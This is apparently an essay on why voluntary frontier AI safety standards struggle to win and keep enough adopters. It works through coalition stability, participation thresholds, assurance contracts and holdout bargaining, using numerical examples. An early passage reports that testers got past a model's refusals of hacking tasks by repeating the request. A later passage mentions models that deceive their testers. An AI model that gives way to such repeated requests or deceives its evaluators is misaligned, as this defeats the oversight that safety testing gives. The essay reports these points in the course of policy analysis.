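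Six months is a reasonable working figure, give or take perhaps three months. But these estimates mostly give the age of the closed model that an open one has just matched, and catching up with the next closed model could take more or less time. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open models will repeat the unusually large jumps in hacking ability that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. CAISI, AISI's US government counterpart, judged GLM-5.2 probably the best open-weight model for hacking at its release, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

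The gap looks wider on safeguards. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks, but the testers got around this by repeating the request a few times. The Decoder reports that when AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, it outperformed GLM-5.2 and helped with offensive hacking without refusing. The users who switch in the invented example would easily find a model to help them, except with attacks that need the newest capabilities.

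Chinese developers have made some safety commitments, but none of the three that signed the Seoul pledge had published the required framework by December 2025. Neither China nor the United States seems likely to agree to slow development. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times, which called Amodei's proposed slowdown an attempt to curb China's AI development, and reports that President Trump also rejected the idea.

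Open weights add a further difficulty because the company that publishes them loses most of its control over them. A holdout with a closed model can join next year, add safeguards to the model it already sells and ban abusive users, whereas one that has published its weights can promise only to be more careful with its next model. Users can strip out the existing model's safeguards and keep copies indefinitely, and even a standard signed by every company would not apply to those copies. Some organisers have left open models out altogether. In August 2026 the White House's voluntary scheme for reviewing the hacking abilities of frontier models reportedly covered only closed ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

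### What partial adoption is worth for each safeguard

The case for partial adoption is strongest for containment, the measures that stop a developer's own models from doing harm that nobody asked for. This kind of harm involves no malicious user who could switch to a developer outside the standard. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the chance of losing control of a model depends on how carefully its developer trains and inspects it, and on whether the developer will hold it back when something looks wrong. Each adopter reduces its own share of the risk, as in the first version of the example. An opponent can reply that containment slows an adopter down, and that if it falls far enough behind, a less careful developer will have the most powerful models. This is possible, but Anthropic, which makes that argument about pausing, still plans to log all its critical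 development work and check its models for dangerous tendencies whatever its rivals do. It evidently does not expect to lose the lead by taking these measures.

Weight security is harder to classify because it depends on what a thief wants. A thief who needs any model above a certain level will rob the least protected developer that has one, so security among companies with similar models is a weakest-link problem. A thief who wants the best model has to rob its owner, whose defences work regardless of what other developers do. That gives the leading developer good reason to protect its weights even if it adopts alone. But a similar open model may appear about six months later, and then both the stolen copy and the security that would have prevented the theft are worth very little.

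Wider adoption can also make weight security less expensive. The stricter grade of protection that Anthropic recommends to the industry depends on the strongest attackers outside a credible safety regime. Developers inside it would not need to treat one another as threats to their weights. When a developer joins, it guards its own models, and the other members have one fewer possible thief to guard against. Simply adding up each developer's efforts leaves out this second benefit.

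The objection to partial adoption is strongest for refusals of dangerous requests. The best answer from supporters of partial adoption is that refusals delay attackers. If the leading developers block a new kind of attack and outsiders need six months to catch up, defenders have six months to find and fix weaknesses with the help of the best models. AISI regards this window as one reason the gap between leading developers and outsiders matters. Most of the benefit is then temporary, but six months' warning of a serious attack could be very valuable.

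The answer works only if defenders use the window, and for some attacks they had no window. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for Firefox into working attacks for about $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but had not yet delivered them to users. GLM-5.3 is freely available, so a refusal by Anthropic or OpenAI would have made little difference. Open models can also help defenders, as when Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself against OpenAI's agents, but this doesn't make the adopters' refusals more valuable.

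Pacing means deliberately slowing frontier development so that safety work can keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wants developers to do this, but accepts that democracies can slow down only as far as their lead over China allows. For example, suppose the leading developers are six months ahead and halve their speed while an outsider carries on as before. The outsider catches up after twelve months, during which the leaders make six months' worth of progress. They have therefore gained six months for safety work, the same length as their lead. If they slowed to a quarter of their former speed, they would still gain six months, but would lose their lead after eight months instead of twelve.

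Six months is well short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei hopes to gain. On these figures, a slowdown by the American leaders alone would help but would not gain enough time, and the outsiders who have to join are the least likely to do so. The six-month estimate is too pessimistic if outsiders depend on the leaders. 80,000 Hours argues that Chinese developers keep up only with American help, mainly chips. If they also learn much from the outputs of American models, which several of them deny, a slowdown at the frontier would slow them too, and the leaders would gain more than six months.

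A larger lead over China might not make a slowdown politically acceptable in the United States. Qian asked people in Washington how large the lead would have to be before the country could slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. If no lead is ever enough, demanding that China join first amounts to refusing to slow down at all.

Shared safety research comes closest to a best-shot good among these safeguards. If one developer finds a reliable way to tell when a model is deceiving its testers and publishes it, every other developer can use the method, including those that signed nothing. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, lists forms of cooperation that include testing each other's models, exchanging alignment methods and reporting near misses. OpenAI and Anthropic carried out a joint evaluation in 2025 with no other participants. Near-miss reporting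 is closer to additive, since each member reports incidents that the others have not had.

Near-universal adoption is unnecessary here. The more likely problem is that too few developers do the research, since a company that expects a rival to publish the answer has little reason to pay for its own. A developer outside the standard also has to apply the published research for its own models to become safer, and it may well decide not to if the new method delays its releases or raises its costs.

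## Which groups of adopters hold together

If a safeguard works only when nearly every capable developer adopts it, the adopters also have to stay in the group. But a member may do better by leaving while the others continue. Economists first studied this problem in price-fixing cartels and later in environmental treaties.

In a simple example, five identical developers each decide whether to adopt a standard. An adopter loses 5 units, but its adoption gives 2 units to each of the five developers, including itself. Adopting therefore leaves a developer 3 units worse off, whatever the others do. This is a five-player prisoner's dilemma, and without an agreement nobody adopts.

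Now suppose that some of the developers form a coalition, whose members decide together whether to adopt and then keep to the decision.

| Adopters | Each adopter gets | Each outsider gets | Joint gain of all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −3 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | −1 | 4 | 10 |
| 3 | 1 | 6 | 15 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 | 20 |
| 5 | 5 | – | 25 |

A coalition of one or two would lose by adopting, so it does nothing and everybody gets 0. A coalition of three adopts, because each member then gains 1.

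### Why three adopters stay and five do not

The usual test of whether such a group will last comes from *On the stability of collusive price leadership* (d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues, 1983). A group is stable if no member would gain by leaving (internal stability) and no outsider would gain by joining (external stability). A developer applying this test has to consider how its own joining or leaving would change what the rest of the group does.

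A group of three adopters is stable. Each member gets 1. If one leaves, the other two stop adopting and the one that left gets 0, so no member wants to leave. An outsider gets 6, and if it joined, each of the four adopters would get 3, so it stays out.

In a group of four, each member gets 3 units, but a member that leaves gets 6 because the other three still find it worthwhile to adopt. In a group of five, a member that leaves gets 8 units instead of 5. Both groups therefore shrink to three. The five developers together then gain 15 units, compared with 25 if all of them adopted.

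The group of three may also never form. A developer gains nothing by joining alone, because a coalition of one has no effect. There are ten possible groups of three, and the model does not determine which forms. Every developer would rather be an outsider with 6 than a member with 1, so each has a reason to wait for the others to join.

d'Aspremont and colleagues were writing about firms that jointly limit their output to raise the price. Firms outside the cartel sell as much as they like at the higher price, so they always earn more than the members. The economist George Stigler had observed in 1950 that the organiser of a merger could expect from other firms "almost every encouragement, in fact, except participation". He thought such arrangements would generally be unstable.

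The 1983 paper proves that a stable cartel always exists in an industry with a finite number of identical firms. The proof builds the cartel one firm at a time, adding an outsider whenever it would gain by joining. No member of the enlarged cartel would then gain by leaving, because the firms are identical and a member that left would be in the same position as the newcomer before it joined. The process ends when no outsider would gain by joining or none is left, and the cartel is then stable.

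The proof fails in an industry with so many firms that each is negligible, because one firm's departure then has no effect on the price and every member would gain by leaving. In one of the paper's examples, a stable cartel has exactly three members in any industry of four or more firms, so its share of the industry shrinks towards zero as the number of firms grows. Frontier AI has few enough developers for one departure to change what the others do, so small stable groups are at least possible.

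### Full participation with little to gain

A treaty has to be self-enforcing when no outside authority can make countries join it or keep to it. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) models such treaties in two ways. The first model jointly determines the number of members, the terms and the behaviour of outsiders. In the second, the same countries face the choice repeatedly and can punish one that defects, but only with punishments that they would not later agree to cancel. Both models imply that treaties achieve little when many countries share the resource.

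Barrett's analysis is also known for the less obvious result that large stable coalitions tend to form when there is little to gain from cooperation. The table below shows why by varying the five developers' cost of adopting, while each adoption still brings everybody 2.

| Cost of adopting | Size of the stable group | Joint gain from that group | Joint gain if all five adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
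| 3 | 2 | 14 | 35 |
| 5 | 3 | 15 | 25 |
| 7 | 4 | 12 | 15 |
| 9 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The stable group is always the smallest one whose members gain by adopting. At a cost of 3, two developers gain by adopting even if the others don't, so the other three can stay out without ending the agreement. At a cost of 9, adoption is barely worthwhile even with all five. Any departure would end the agreement, so all five stay, but their joint gain is only 5. A long list of members is therefore weak evidence that a voluntary standard achieves much.

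Some environmental treaties have had more members and more success than these models predict. *Modesty Pays* (Finus, 2004) drops the usual assumption that members choose the target that is best for them jointly, since such a target is ambitious and invites free riding. In the example, if a lighter standard costs each adopter 0.7 and gives every developer 0.8 per adoption, each developer gains from its own adoption, so all five adopt without any agreement. Their joint gain is 16.5, slightly more than three adopters of the demanding standard produce. If the lighter standard cost 0.5 and gave 0.6, all five would still adopt, but the joint gain would be only 12.5.

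### A threshold of five

Organisers who want all five developers to adopt the demanding standard can add a participation threshold, the minimum number of developers that must join before the agreement takes effect. Without a threshold, a developer that leaves the group of five gets 8 from the work of the other four, but with a threshold of five, nobody adopts if it refuses.

| | Developer joins | Developer refuses |
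|---|---|---|
| The other four adopt in any case | 5 | 8 |
| The agreement needs all five | 5 | 0 |

The threshold ends free riding, because a developer that refuses has nobody else's safety work to benefit from. It also means the agreement needs every developer. One refusal would reduce the result for each of the other four from 5 units to 0, rather than to 3 as it would without the threshold. Together those four would lose 20 units, while the refusing developer would lose only 5. Any of the five can threaten to stop the agreement unless it gets softer terms.

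A threshold of four removes this veto if all five developers are willing, since any four are enough. But free riding then returns, because the developer left outside gets 8 while each member gets 3. The organisers cannot avoid both problems by choosing a different threshold, because a threshold stops a developer from free riding only if the agreement fails without that developer, which also gives that developer a veto.

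Treaty negotiators often accept this trade. Almost all international environmental treaties contain a minimum participation clause, and *The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* (McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund, 2011) gives several examples. To take effect, the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer needed at least 11 countries that together accounted for two-thirds of the consumption of ozone-depleting substances in 1986. A convention on the marine environment of the North-East Atlantic needed all 13 of its parties.

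Thresholds based on shares spread the veto unevenly. Suppose the five developers own 40, 20, 20, 10 and 10 per cent of the computing power used to train frontier models, and a standard requires 80 per cent. The largest has a veto, because the other four own only 60 per cent. Any one of those four can stay out without stopping the agreement. If the organisers instead count developers and require all five, the smallest has the same veto as the largest. This may help explain why *Minimum Participation Rules in International Environmental Agreements* (2015), a survey of climate negotiators, found that small countries with little bargaining power tend to prefer large membership thresholds.

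*Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Treaties* (Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice, 2003; final version 2009) examines why a country that hopes to free ride would agree to a rule that stops it. In the model, countries first set a minimum participation threshold, then decide whether to sign, and finally choose their policies. Letting countries set the threshold increases participation, although the agreement that forms may still leave some of them out.

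McEvoy and colleagues use a special case of this model, in which nobody knows when they vote who will adopt the standard. For the five developers, a threshold of three gives each a three-in-five chance of getting 1 and a two-in-five chance of getting 6, an average of 3. The average rises to 4 with a threshold of four and to 5 with a threshold of five, so all of them vote for five. A developer that was sure it would not adopt would vote for four, because it would then get 8. Organisers should therefore settle the threshold early, before developers know whether the others will go ahead without them.

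### Thresholds as contracts

An assurance contract is a promise that binds only if enough other people make it. Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, illustrates this with a town that needs a dike against flooding. A resident who helps build it gets 900 if the others help too and loses 100 if they don't. A resident who stays home while the others build gets 950.

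The mayor can remove the risk of wasted effort by promising that work will begin only if enough people turn up, but residents still get more by free riding (950) than by helping (900). If the mayor announces that the dike needs everyone in town, each resident has to choose between helping for 900 and staying home for nothing. This requirement works like the developers' threshold of five, but is set by contract.

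As in the stag hunt, pessimism can still make an assurance contract fail. If signing takes even a little effort, such as a walk to the town hall, a resident who expects someone else to refuse is better off staying home. Developers could likewise hold back if reviewing and announcing a commitment takes some work. *Reaching for the Threshold* (2025), a study of treaty ratification, treats participation thresholds as a way to address doubt about other states' willingness. Thresholds protect participants who trusted the wrong partners, but they don't remove the doubt.

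Tabarrok's dominant assurance contract adds a bonus, which a sponsor pays to each signer if the contract gets fewer signatures than the sponsor required. If enough people sign, each pays the sponsor a set price, and the sponsor provides the public good. Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017) gives an example in which the good is worth $100 to each person and the price is $80, so someone whose signature decides the outcome gains $20 by signing.

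For the five developers, a foundation might promise 0.5 units to every developer that signs if the threshold of five is not met.

| The other four developers | Developer signs | Developer refuses |
|---|---|---|
| All sign | 5 | 0 |
| At least one refuses | 0.5 | 0 |

Signing is now better whatever the others do, which makes it a dominant strategy. If all five see this, they all sign and the foundation pays nothing. If one refuses, the foundation owes 2 units in total. Tabarrok compares the bonus to a guarantee of bank deposits, which never has to pay out because it prevents a bank run.

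The contract depends on making people pivotal, so that the project stops if any one of them refuses. If the contract needs only three signatures out of five, exactly three people sign in equilibrium and the other two free ride. Tabarrok writes that the public good problem disappears only at this "pivot point", where each person has to pay to get the good, as they would in a shop.

Uncertainty about how much people value the good makes this point hard to find. If each person's valuation is equally likely to lie anywhere between zero and some maximum, and the good costs nothing to produce, Tabarrok's formulas give a sponsor with five customers a most profitable threshold of three. The contract then succeeds only half the time. If valuations cluster closely together, the sponsor can require everyone to accept and usually succeed. The LessWrong post *scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts*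 argues that these contracts are unlikely to raise much money under realistic conditions, because it is hard to identify many people who value a good above some minimum. Frontier developers are few enough to identify easily, but it is still hard to work out how much each one values a standard.

Some experimental evidence supports the bonus. According to Cato Unbound, Cason and Zubrickas found in 2017 that these contracts increase the provision of public goods. In Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026), Tabarrok says that laboratory tests he ran with the same two economists also worked, but he invented these contracts and is not a neutral judge of them.

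A more important difference is that the model's sponsor makes one offer, which people can only accept or reject. When developers negotiate, a frontier developer can reject an offer and ask for better terms, and a bonus of 0.5 will not change its mind if it expects a concession worth several units.

### What people do in experiments

Laboratory tests suggest that people use thresholds sensibly when everyone has to contribute, and less well when some can stay out. McEvoy and colleagues put 72 people into groups of six that stayed together for 20 rounds. Each person began a round with 10 units and could pay all 10 to contribute. In the simplest version, each contribution gave 4.5 units to each of the six members, so everyone ended the round with 10 if nobody contributed and 27 if everyone did. Each group first voted on how many members an agreement needed. Its members then decided one by one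 whether to join, seeing how many had already joined.

When every contribution was useful, 61.1 per cent of votes went to a threshold of six, which won 71.7 per cent of the ballots. Agreements formed in most rounds, and most agreements included everyone. The groups did significantly better than groups in earlier studies that had similar incentives but no vote on a threshold.

In other sessions, contributions after the third added nothing, so an agreement of three was best for the group. In the simplest version, it gave each member 13.5 and each outsider 23.5. A threshold of three received only 49.2 per cent of the ballots, and a threshold of six, which wasted three contributions, received 25.8 per cent. An agreement of three formed in 23 per cent of rounds and an agreement of six in 18 per cent. When a group chose a threshold of three, an agreement of three formed only about half the time.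 Some people refused to join although they could see that their refusal would stop the agreement and cost them money. McEvoy and colleagues think these people disliked earning less than the outsiders.

Developers might behave the same way for a more self-interested reason. A company that competes with the outsiders cares about its position relative to theirs. A member of the three-developer group gains 1 while two rivals gain 6, so it may prefer that everyone get nothing.

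*Minimum Participation Rules for the Provision of Public Goods* (Gerber, Neitzel and Wichardt, 2012) tested whether a lower participation threshold produces more agreements. Players were in groups of four, and anyone who joined an agreement had to contribute everything. For every 10 units a player started with, an agreement of four gave each player 16, and an agreement of three gave its members 12 and the outsider up to 22. In some groups an agreement needed all four players, in others it needed three, and in the rest players tried for four and could settle for three if that failed.

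Groups that needed only three players formed slightly fewer agreements than groups that needed all four, though the difference was too small to be reliable. Groups earned the most when they started by requiring all four players, whether or not they could lower that requirement afterwards.

The two experiments point to different conclusions about fairness. A substantial proportion of Gerber and colleagues' groups formed agreements of three when they could, which the researchers see as evidence that few people strongly object to unequal results. The difference may be because their players had to tolerate one free rider in four, while McEvoy's had to tolerate three in six. In both experiments, the rules made every member of an agreement contribute, which no organiser of a voluntary safety standard can do.

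### Developers who differ

Unlike the five identical developers in the example, real developers differ. Suppose one of the five cares little about the industry's reputation and gets only 0.8 from each adoption. Even if all five adopt, it gains 4 and pays 5, so it refuses. With a threshold of five, no one then adopts, although the other four could have adopted without that developer for a net gain of 3 each.

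Weikard, Wangler and Freytag (2015), in *Minimum Participation Rules with Heterogeneous Countries*, find that full participation would be efficient but that unequal countries do not always choose it as their threshold. Organisers who do not know which developers are willing to adopt have another reason to set a lower threshold. In the table below, each developer has an independent 90 per cent chance of being willing, and an unwilling one still gets 2 from each adoption.

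| Threshold | Chance that enough developers are willing | Joint gain if the agreement takes effect | Average joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99% | 15 | 14.9 |
| 4 | 92% | 20 | 18.4 |
| 5 | 59% | 25 | 14.8 |

A threshold of four is best here, even though it lets one developer free ride. But if each developer were 98 per cent likely to be willing to join, a threshold of five would be worth 22.6 on average and a threshold of four only 19.9. The results of the experiment with groups of four supported a strict threshold, but its players were identical and stood to gain equally from full participation. Organisers who expect even one frontier developer to refuse on any terms should probably not require every developer to join.

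### Cheating after the threshold

A developer can count towards the threshold by joining, but the benefits depend on how many developers actually adopt the standard. If all five sign and one secretly does nothing, the cheat gets 8 instead of 5. If the others would stop adopting as soon as they discovered this, leaving everybody with 0, a developer is better off cheating only when the chance of discovery is below 37.5 per cent. In the group of three, a cheat gets 4 instead of 1, so cheating is better whenever the chance of discovery is below 75 per cent. Cheating is easier to deter in the full agreement because each member has more to lose if the agreement collapses.

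This is one reason Barrett (2008) argues in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that a climate treaty must enforce compliance as well as participation. He considers using trade restrictions but warns that powerful ones may not be credible. The threat to stop adopting the standard if someone cheats has the same weakness. If four honest developers catch the fifth cheating, they get 3 each if they keep adopting and 0 if they stop. They would rather keep adopting, so a developer that expects this has little reason to fear the threat.

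### Whether the others will lower the threshold

A threshold of five works only if developers believe that the others would abandon the agreement without them. Suppose one developer refuses and the agreement fails. The other four can sign a new agreement with a threshold of four and get 3 each instead of nothing, while the one that refused gets 8. A developer that expects this will refuse to join, because it would get 8 instead of the 5 it would get by joining.

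The same reasoning applies to the remaining four. If one of them refuses and the other three go ahead, the one that refuses gets 6 instead of 3. The refusals stop when three adopters remain, because two developers would not adopt without a third. So if everyone expects the threshold to fall after each refusal, a nominal threshold of five still produces the stable group of three.

People in the laboratory were less calculating than this. Gerber and colleagues let groups that failed to recruit four players settle for three. Each player could have refused in the first round and hoped to be the outsider in the second, but these groups still did about as well as any others. However, they had only one second attempt, under fixed rules, while developers that negotiate for months have many more chances to reopen the terms.

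Requiring unanimous consent to change the threshold would not help much. The developer that refused would gladly consent to a lower threshold, since it gains most from the change. The organisers need an outsider that can prevent the change and has a reason to do so, such as a government that would treat the agreement's failure as grounds for legislation.

The type of safeguard also affects whether the threat is credible. The five-developer example assumes that each adopter adds to the total benefit, so four adopters are always tempted to go on without the fifth. With a pure weakest-link good, where everyone is only as protected as the least careful developer allows, four adopters would gain nothing without the fifth. They would have no reason to lower the threshold, and the fifth developer's veto would be as strong as it can be.

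## How a developer whose consent is needed weakens a standard

A participation threshold of five gives each of the five developers a veto, and a developer can trade its veto for easier terms. In the running example, where adopting takes 5 units from the adopter and gives 2 to everyone, each developer gets 5 if all adopt and 0 if the agreement fails. Suppose one developer, E, offers to sign only if the standard exempts it from the work. The other four would then get 3 each, which is worse than 5 but better than 0, so they accept, and E gets 8 instead of 5.

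A second developer can now make the same demand, because the three remaining adopters would still get 1 each.

| Exempt developers | Each adopter gets | Each exempt developer gets | Joint gain of all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | – | 25 |
| 1 | 3 | 8 | 20 |
| 2 | 1 | 6 | 15 |
| 3 | −1 | 4 | 10 |

A third exemption would end the agreement, because the two remaining adopters would each lose 1 under it and get 0 without it. Exemptions therefore stop at two, leaving three adopters. The stable group that forms without a threshold is the same size, but here all five companies are listed as signatories.

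E's threat has a weakness, because E also loses 5 units if the others refuse the exemption and the agreement fails. If E were sure that the others would hold firm, it would sign on full terms. The outcome depends on which side could better withstand a failed agreement, or can at least make the other side think it could.

### Sources of bargaining power

A developer can demand very little unless it is pivotal. A rule can make a developer pivotal, as the threshold of five does. The technology can too, if the standard covers a weakest-link safeguard or the developer has the most capable model. But all five developers in the example are equally pivotal, so some other factor must determine which of them gets an exemption.

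One advantage in bargaining is being able to tolerate the outcome without an agreement. Another is writing the first draft. *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (Gilligan, 2004) gives a numerical example that can be read as five states polluting the same water. Each would like to pollute at level 1 and have the others not pollute at all. One state proposes a treaty, which takes effect if every invited state accepts. The proposer allows itself 0.49 and each of the others 0.25.

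If the fifth state would prefer to pollute at level 2, the proposer has to allow it 1.34, a cut of only a third. The other three states must cut their pollution by almost nine-tenths. The fifth state gets these terms because it suffers least if the talks fail. Without a treaty, it loses 4 units to its neighbours' pollution, while each neighbour loses 7. A frontier developer that causes much of the industry's risk may be in a similar position, particularly if it expects to win customers while the talks drag on.

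Investing in safety early can weaken a developer's bargaining position. Harstad (2024), in *On International Cooperation*, notes that a country that has already invested in renewable energy can limit emissions cheaply, so it tends to get a smaller emissions allowance in negotiations than one that has invested less. Countries that foresee this invest less beforehand, and they can all end up worse off than with no treaty. A developer that expects negotiations over a safety standard could put off hiring a testing team for the same reason.

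Patience also helps a holdout. *Bargaining with incomplete information* finds that bargainers with high delay costs are at a disadvantage. In the running example, E's exemption leaves each of the others 2 units worse off. If they each lose half a unit for every month without an agreement, they would rather concede at once than wait more than four months for E to give in. Organisers are probably the least patient participants if they have already announced a signing ceremony.

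E may also be the only developer that knows what the standard would cost it. If that cost were 11 units, E would lose 1 unit by adopting even if everyone else did, so it would join only on easier terms. Suppose E claims that its cost is 11, and the other four can't check this but expect E to give in if its cost is really 5. By refusing the exemption, they each get 5 if E is bluffing and 0 if it isn't. By granting it, they each get 3 for certain, so they do better on average to grant it whenever they think E's claim is more than 40 per cent likely to be true. A developer whose cost is really 5 therefore has good reason to make the same claim.

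A developer can strengthen its position by making it hard for itself to back down. It might announce that it will never accept outside testing, or send negotiators who have no authority to agree to it. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg, 2023) studies this tactic in a model where players divide a fixed sum. Before each round, every player can declare the smallest share it will accept, and each declaration has some chance of holding. If the deal needs everyone's consent, there is always an equilibrium with wasteful delay, and the delay gets worse as the number of players grows. If the deal needs the consent of all but one, the delay disappears, because the others can leave out a player that asks for too much.

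That remedy works less well for a safety standard. In the model, players compete for a place in the deal because the others can agree without them and give them nothing. A developer left out of a safety standard still gets 8 units from the others' work, so it has no reason to compete for a place unless outsiders face some penalty.

### What developers ask for

Outsiders can easily spot a full exemption, so a developer may prefer a less conspicuous concession. The examples below are invented.

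| Concession | Example | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Lower requirement | Outside testers get two days with a model instead of four weeks | Every signatory |
| Vague wording | The text asks for "appropriate" testing and names no test | Every signatory |
| Exemption | The rules leave out open-weight models | Developers that publish weights |
| Delay | The duties start with the next generation of models | Developers with a release due soon |
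| Self-assessment | A developer's own staff certify that it complies | Signatories that would fail an outside check |
| No penalty | The text gives no consequence for a breach | Signatories that expect to breach it |

Weakening a standard for everyone can reduce safety more than giving one developer a special deal. Suppose E would accept half the standard, which costs its adopter 2.5 units and gives each developer 1 unit. If all five developers adopt the half standard, each gets a net 2.5. If E adopts half and the others adopt the full standard, E gets 6.5 and the others get 4 each. Even if E is completely exempt, the others get 3 each, which is more than 2.5. The drawback of a special deal is that it shows the next developer how much it could gain by refusing.

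Self-assessment without a penalty weakens a standard most, because it lets any signatory quietly take the exemption that E had to demand. The 2023 White House commitments had no penalty, and the Seoul text let signatories choose their own thresholds. Both look like concessions of this kind, but the organisers may instead have started with modest aims.

Such concessions attract little attention if the public judges an agreement by its list of signatories. In 1996 Downs and colleagues gave the example of the Mediterranean Plan, which won consensus by removing any meaningful restriction on dumping and providing no means of enforcement. In *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?* (2013), Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues consider it too simple to say that deeper agreements attract fewer countries, because depth has several dimensions, such as how specific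 the obligations are. A negotiator can therefore keep an impressive requirement but agree to define it less precisely.

### The least enthusiastic party

The political scientist Arild Underdal described the general problem in a 1980 book on fisheries in the North-East Atlantic. According to his "law of the least ambitious program", when an arrangement needs the agreement of all the significant parties, they will do no more than the least enthusiastic one accepts. Hovi and Sprinz explain in *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program* (2006) that the law assumes that decisions are unanimous, that the parties care only about their own results, and that they judge the proposal purely on its merits, without side payments or political pressure.

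Underdal later added that only pivotal parties have a veto in practice. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change, for example, took effect even though the United States repudiated it. But vetoes are more common in practice than in written rules. In a database of international environmental regimes that Hovi and Sprinz cite, unanimity or consensus accounts for 47 per cent of the formal decision rules and 79 per cent of those actually used.

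The least enthusiastic party does not always get its way, even when it has a veto. In the 1980s Britain was the most reluctant member in negotiations over a European directive on large combustion plants, including power plants. The other governments compensated Britain's allies in the negotiations until it was isolated, and it then made concessions. Organisers of a safety standard could try the same approach by first satisfying the developers that share some of E's objections.

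The order of votes can matter too. Suppose developers vote on a strict text and a lax one in turn, and all of them prefer either text to no standard. Those who prefer the second text can reject the first, knowing that the others will then accept the second. This works only if everyone believes that the second vote is the last, which is hard to arrange when companies can keep talking.

In *Decision Making in Political Systems*, Tsebelis (1995) calls an individual or group a "veto player" if their agreement is necessary to change the status quo. Hovi and Sprinz explain that his theory, unlike Underdal's law, favours whatever rule already exists, whether weak or strict. Adding a veto player never makes change easier, and change is harder when the players want very different things. A reluctant developer is therefore in a strong position both before any standard exists and later, if someone wants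 to make the standard stricter.

### Private costs in a large group

Unanimity is especially hard to reach when there are many parties and only each party knows what it would lose by agreeing. In *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, Mailath and Postlewaite (1990) consider a proposal that everyone must approve. Each person privately knows what approval is worth to them, and these values are independent. As the group grows, the chance that it approves a worthwhile proposal approaches zero. In one of their examples, this happens even though everyone knows that the proposal would benefit the group as a whole.

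Part of the difficulty is that unanimous agreement becomes less likely as more developers are needed. If each developer is 90 per cent likely to accept, as in the earlier example, all of a group of twenty, the number that eventually signed the Seoul commitments, would accept only 12 per cent of the time. Developers that gain a lot could pay those that lose, which might seem to solve this.

Lehrer and Neeman (2000), in *The Scope of Anonymous Voluntary Bargaining Under Asymmetric Information*, explain why compensation fails in large groups. Those who gain understate their gains in order to pay less, and those who lose exaggerate their losses in order to receive more. Only the risk that a lie will prevent the deal restrains them, and this risk shrinks as the group grows. Suppose a deal is worth 5 units to a developer, and exaggerating its costs would bring it 1 unit more if the deal went through.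 If the lie has a one-in-five chance of preventing the deal, lying yields an average of 4.8 units, less than the 5 from honesty. If the chance is one in a hundred, lying yields an average of 5.94.

Their historical example comes from American oil fields. People generally agreed that running each field as a single unit was efficient. Yet in 1975, more than a century after the first American discovery of oil, as many as 60 per cent of the fields in Oklahoma and 80 per cent in Texas were not completely unified.

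These results describe what happens as groups become very large, so they apply better to pledges that invite dozens of companies than to talks among the handful of frontier developers. With only five developers, each has to take seriously the chance that its own exaggeration will end the talks. The results also give organisers a reason to negotiate the text only with the developers they need and let the others sign afterwards.

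### Breadth or strictness

Organisers can avoid giving any developer a veto by setting one level of strictness for all and accepting that some developers will stay out. Suppose the strictest levels that five developers will accept are 9, 8, 7, 6 and 2, and any developer that stays out operates at level 1.

| Level of the standard | Developers that adopt it | Sum of all five levels | Lowest level |
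|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 13 | 1 |
| 8 | 2 | 19 | 1 |
| 7 | 3 | 23 | 1 |
| 6 | 4 | 25 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 10 | 2 |

If overall safety is the sum of the developers' levels, the best choice is a level 6 standard that four developers adopt while the fifth stays at level 1. This scores 25, compared with 10 for all five at level 2. If overall safety equals the lowest developer's level, all five at level 2 is better, with a score of 2 rather than 1. Most safeguards fall somewhere in between. If protection is a weighted mixture of the average and the lowest level, the universal standard is better only when the lowest level has more than three-quarters of the weight, because the average is 5 with four adopters at level 6 and 2 with all five at level 2.

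This choice arises only because every adopter must meet the same level. If each developer instead adopted the strictest level it would accept, the sum would be 32 and the lowest level would be 2, which is at least as good as any row of the table on both measures. Gilligan makes this argument about treaties. In his pollution example, leaving out the reluctant fifth state raises total pollution from 2.18 to 3.47. The three states that accept the proposer's terms also cut their pollution less, because they get less in return.

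Separate levels are harder to arrange when only each developer knows its own costs. A developer that would accept level 9 can claim it could manage only 6. It may also accept 9 only if its rivals carry the same burden, in which case a lower level for E would reduce what the others will accept.

A modest standard can also hold more members, as in Finus's example. In Harstad's model, *w* is the weight each member gives to the other members' interests when the members set their contributions. It is 1 if each member counts the others' interests as fully as its own, and lower if the bargaining is less ambitious. A stable agreement has at most 1 + 2/*w* members. If it has *m* members, each contributes an amount proportional to *w*(*m* − 1). The table below applies this to an industry with five identical developers.

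| *w* | Members | Contribution of each member | Total contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 5 | 1 | 5 |

When *w* falls from 1 to 0.5, two more developers join and nobody contributes less, because each member now takes account of four others instead of two. When *w* falls further, to 0.25, the agreement could hold nine members, but there are only five developers, so no more can join and each contributes half as much.

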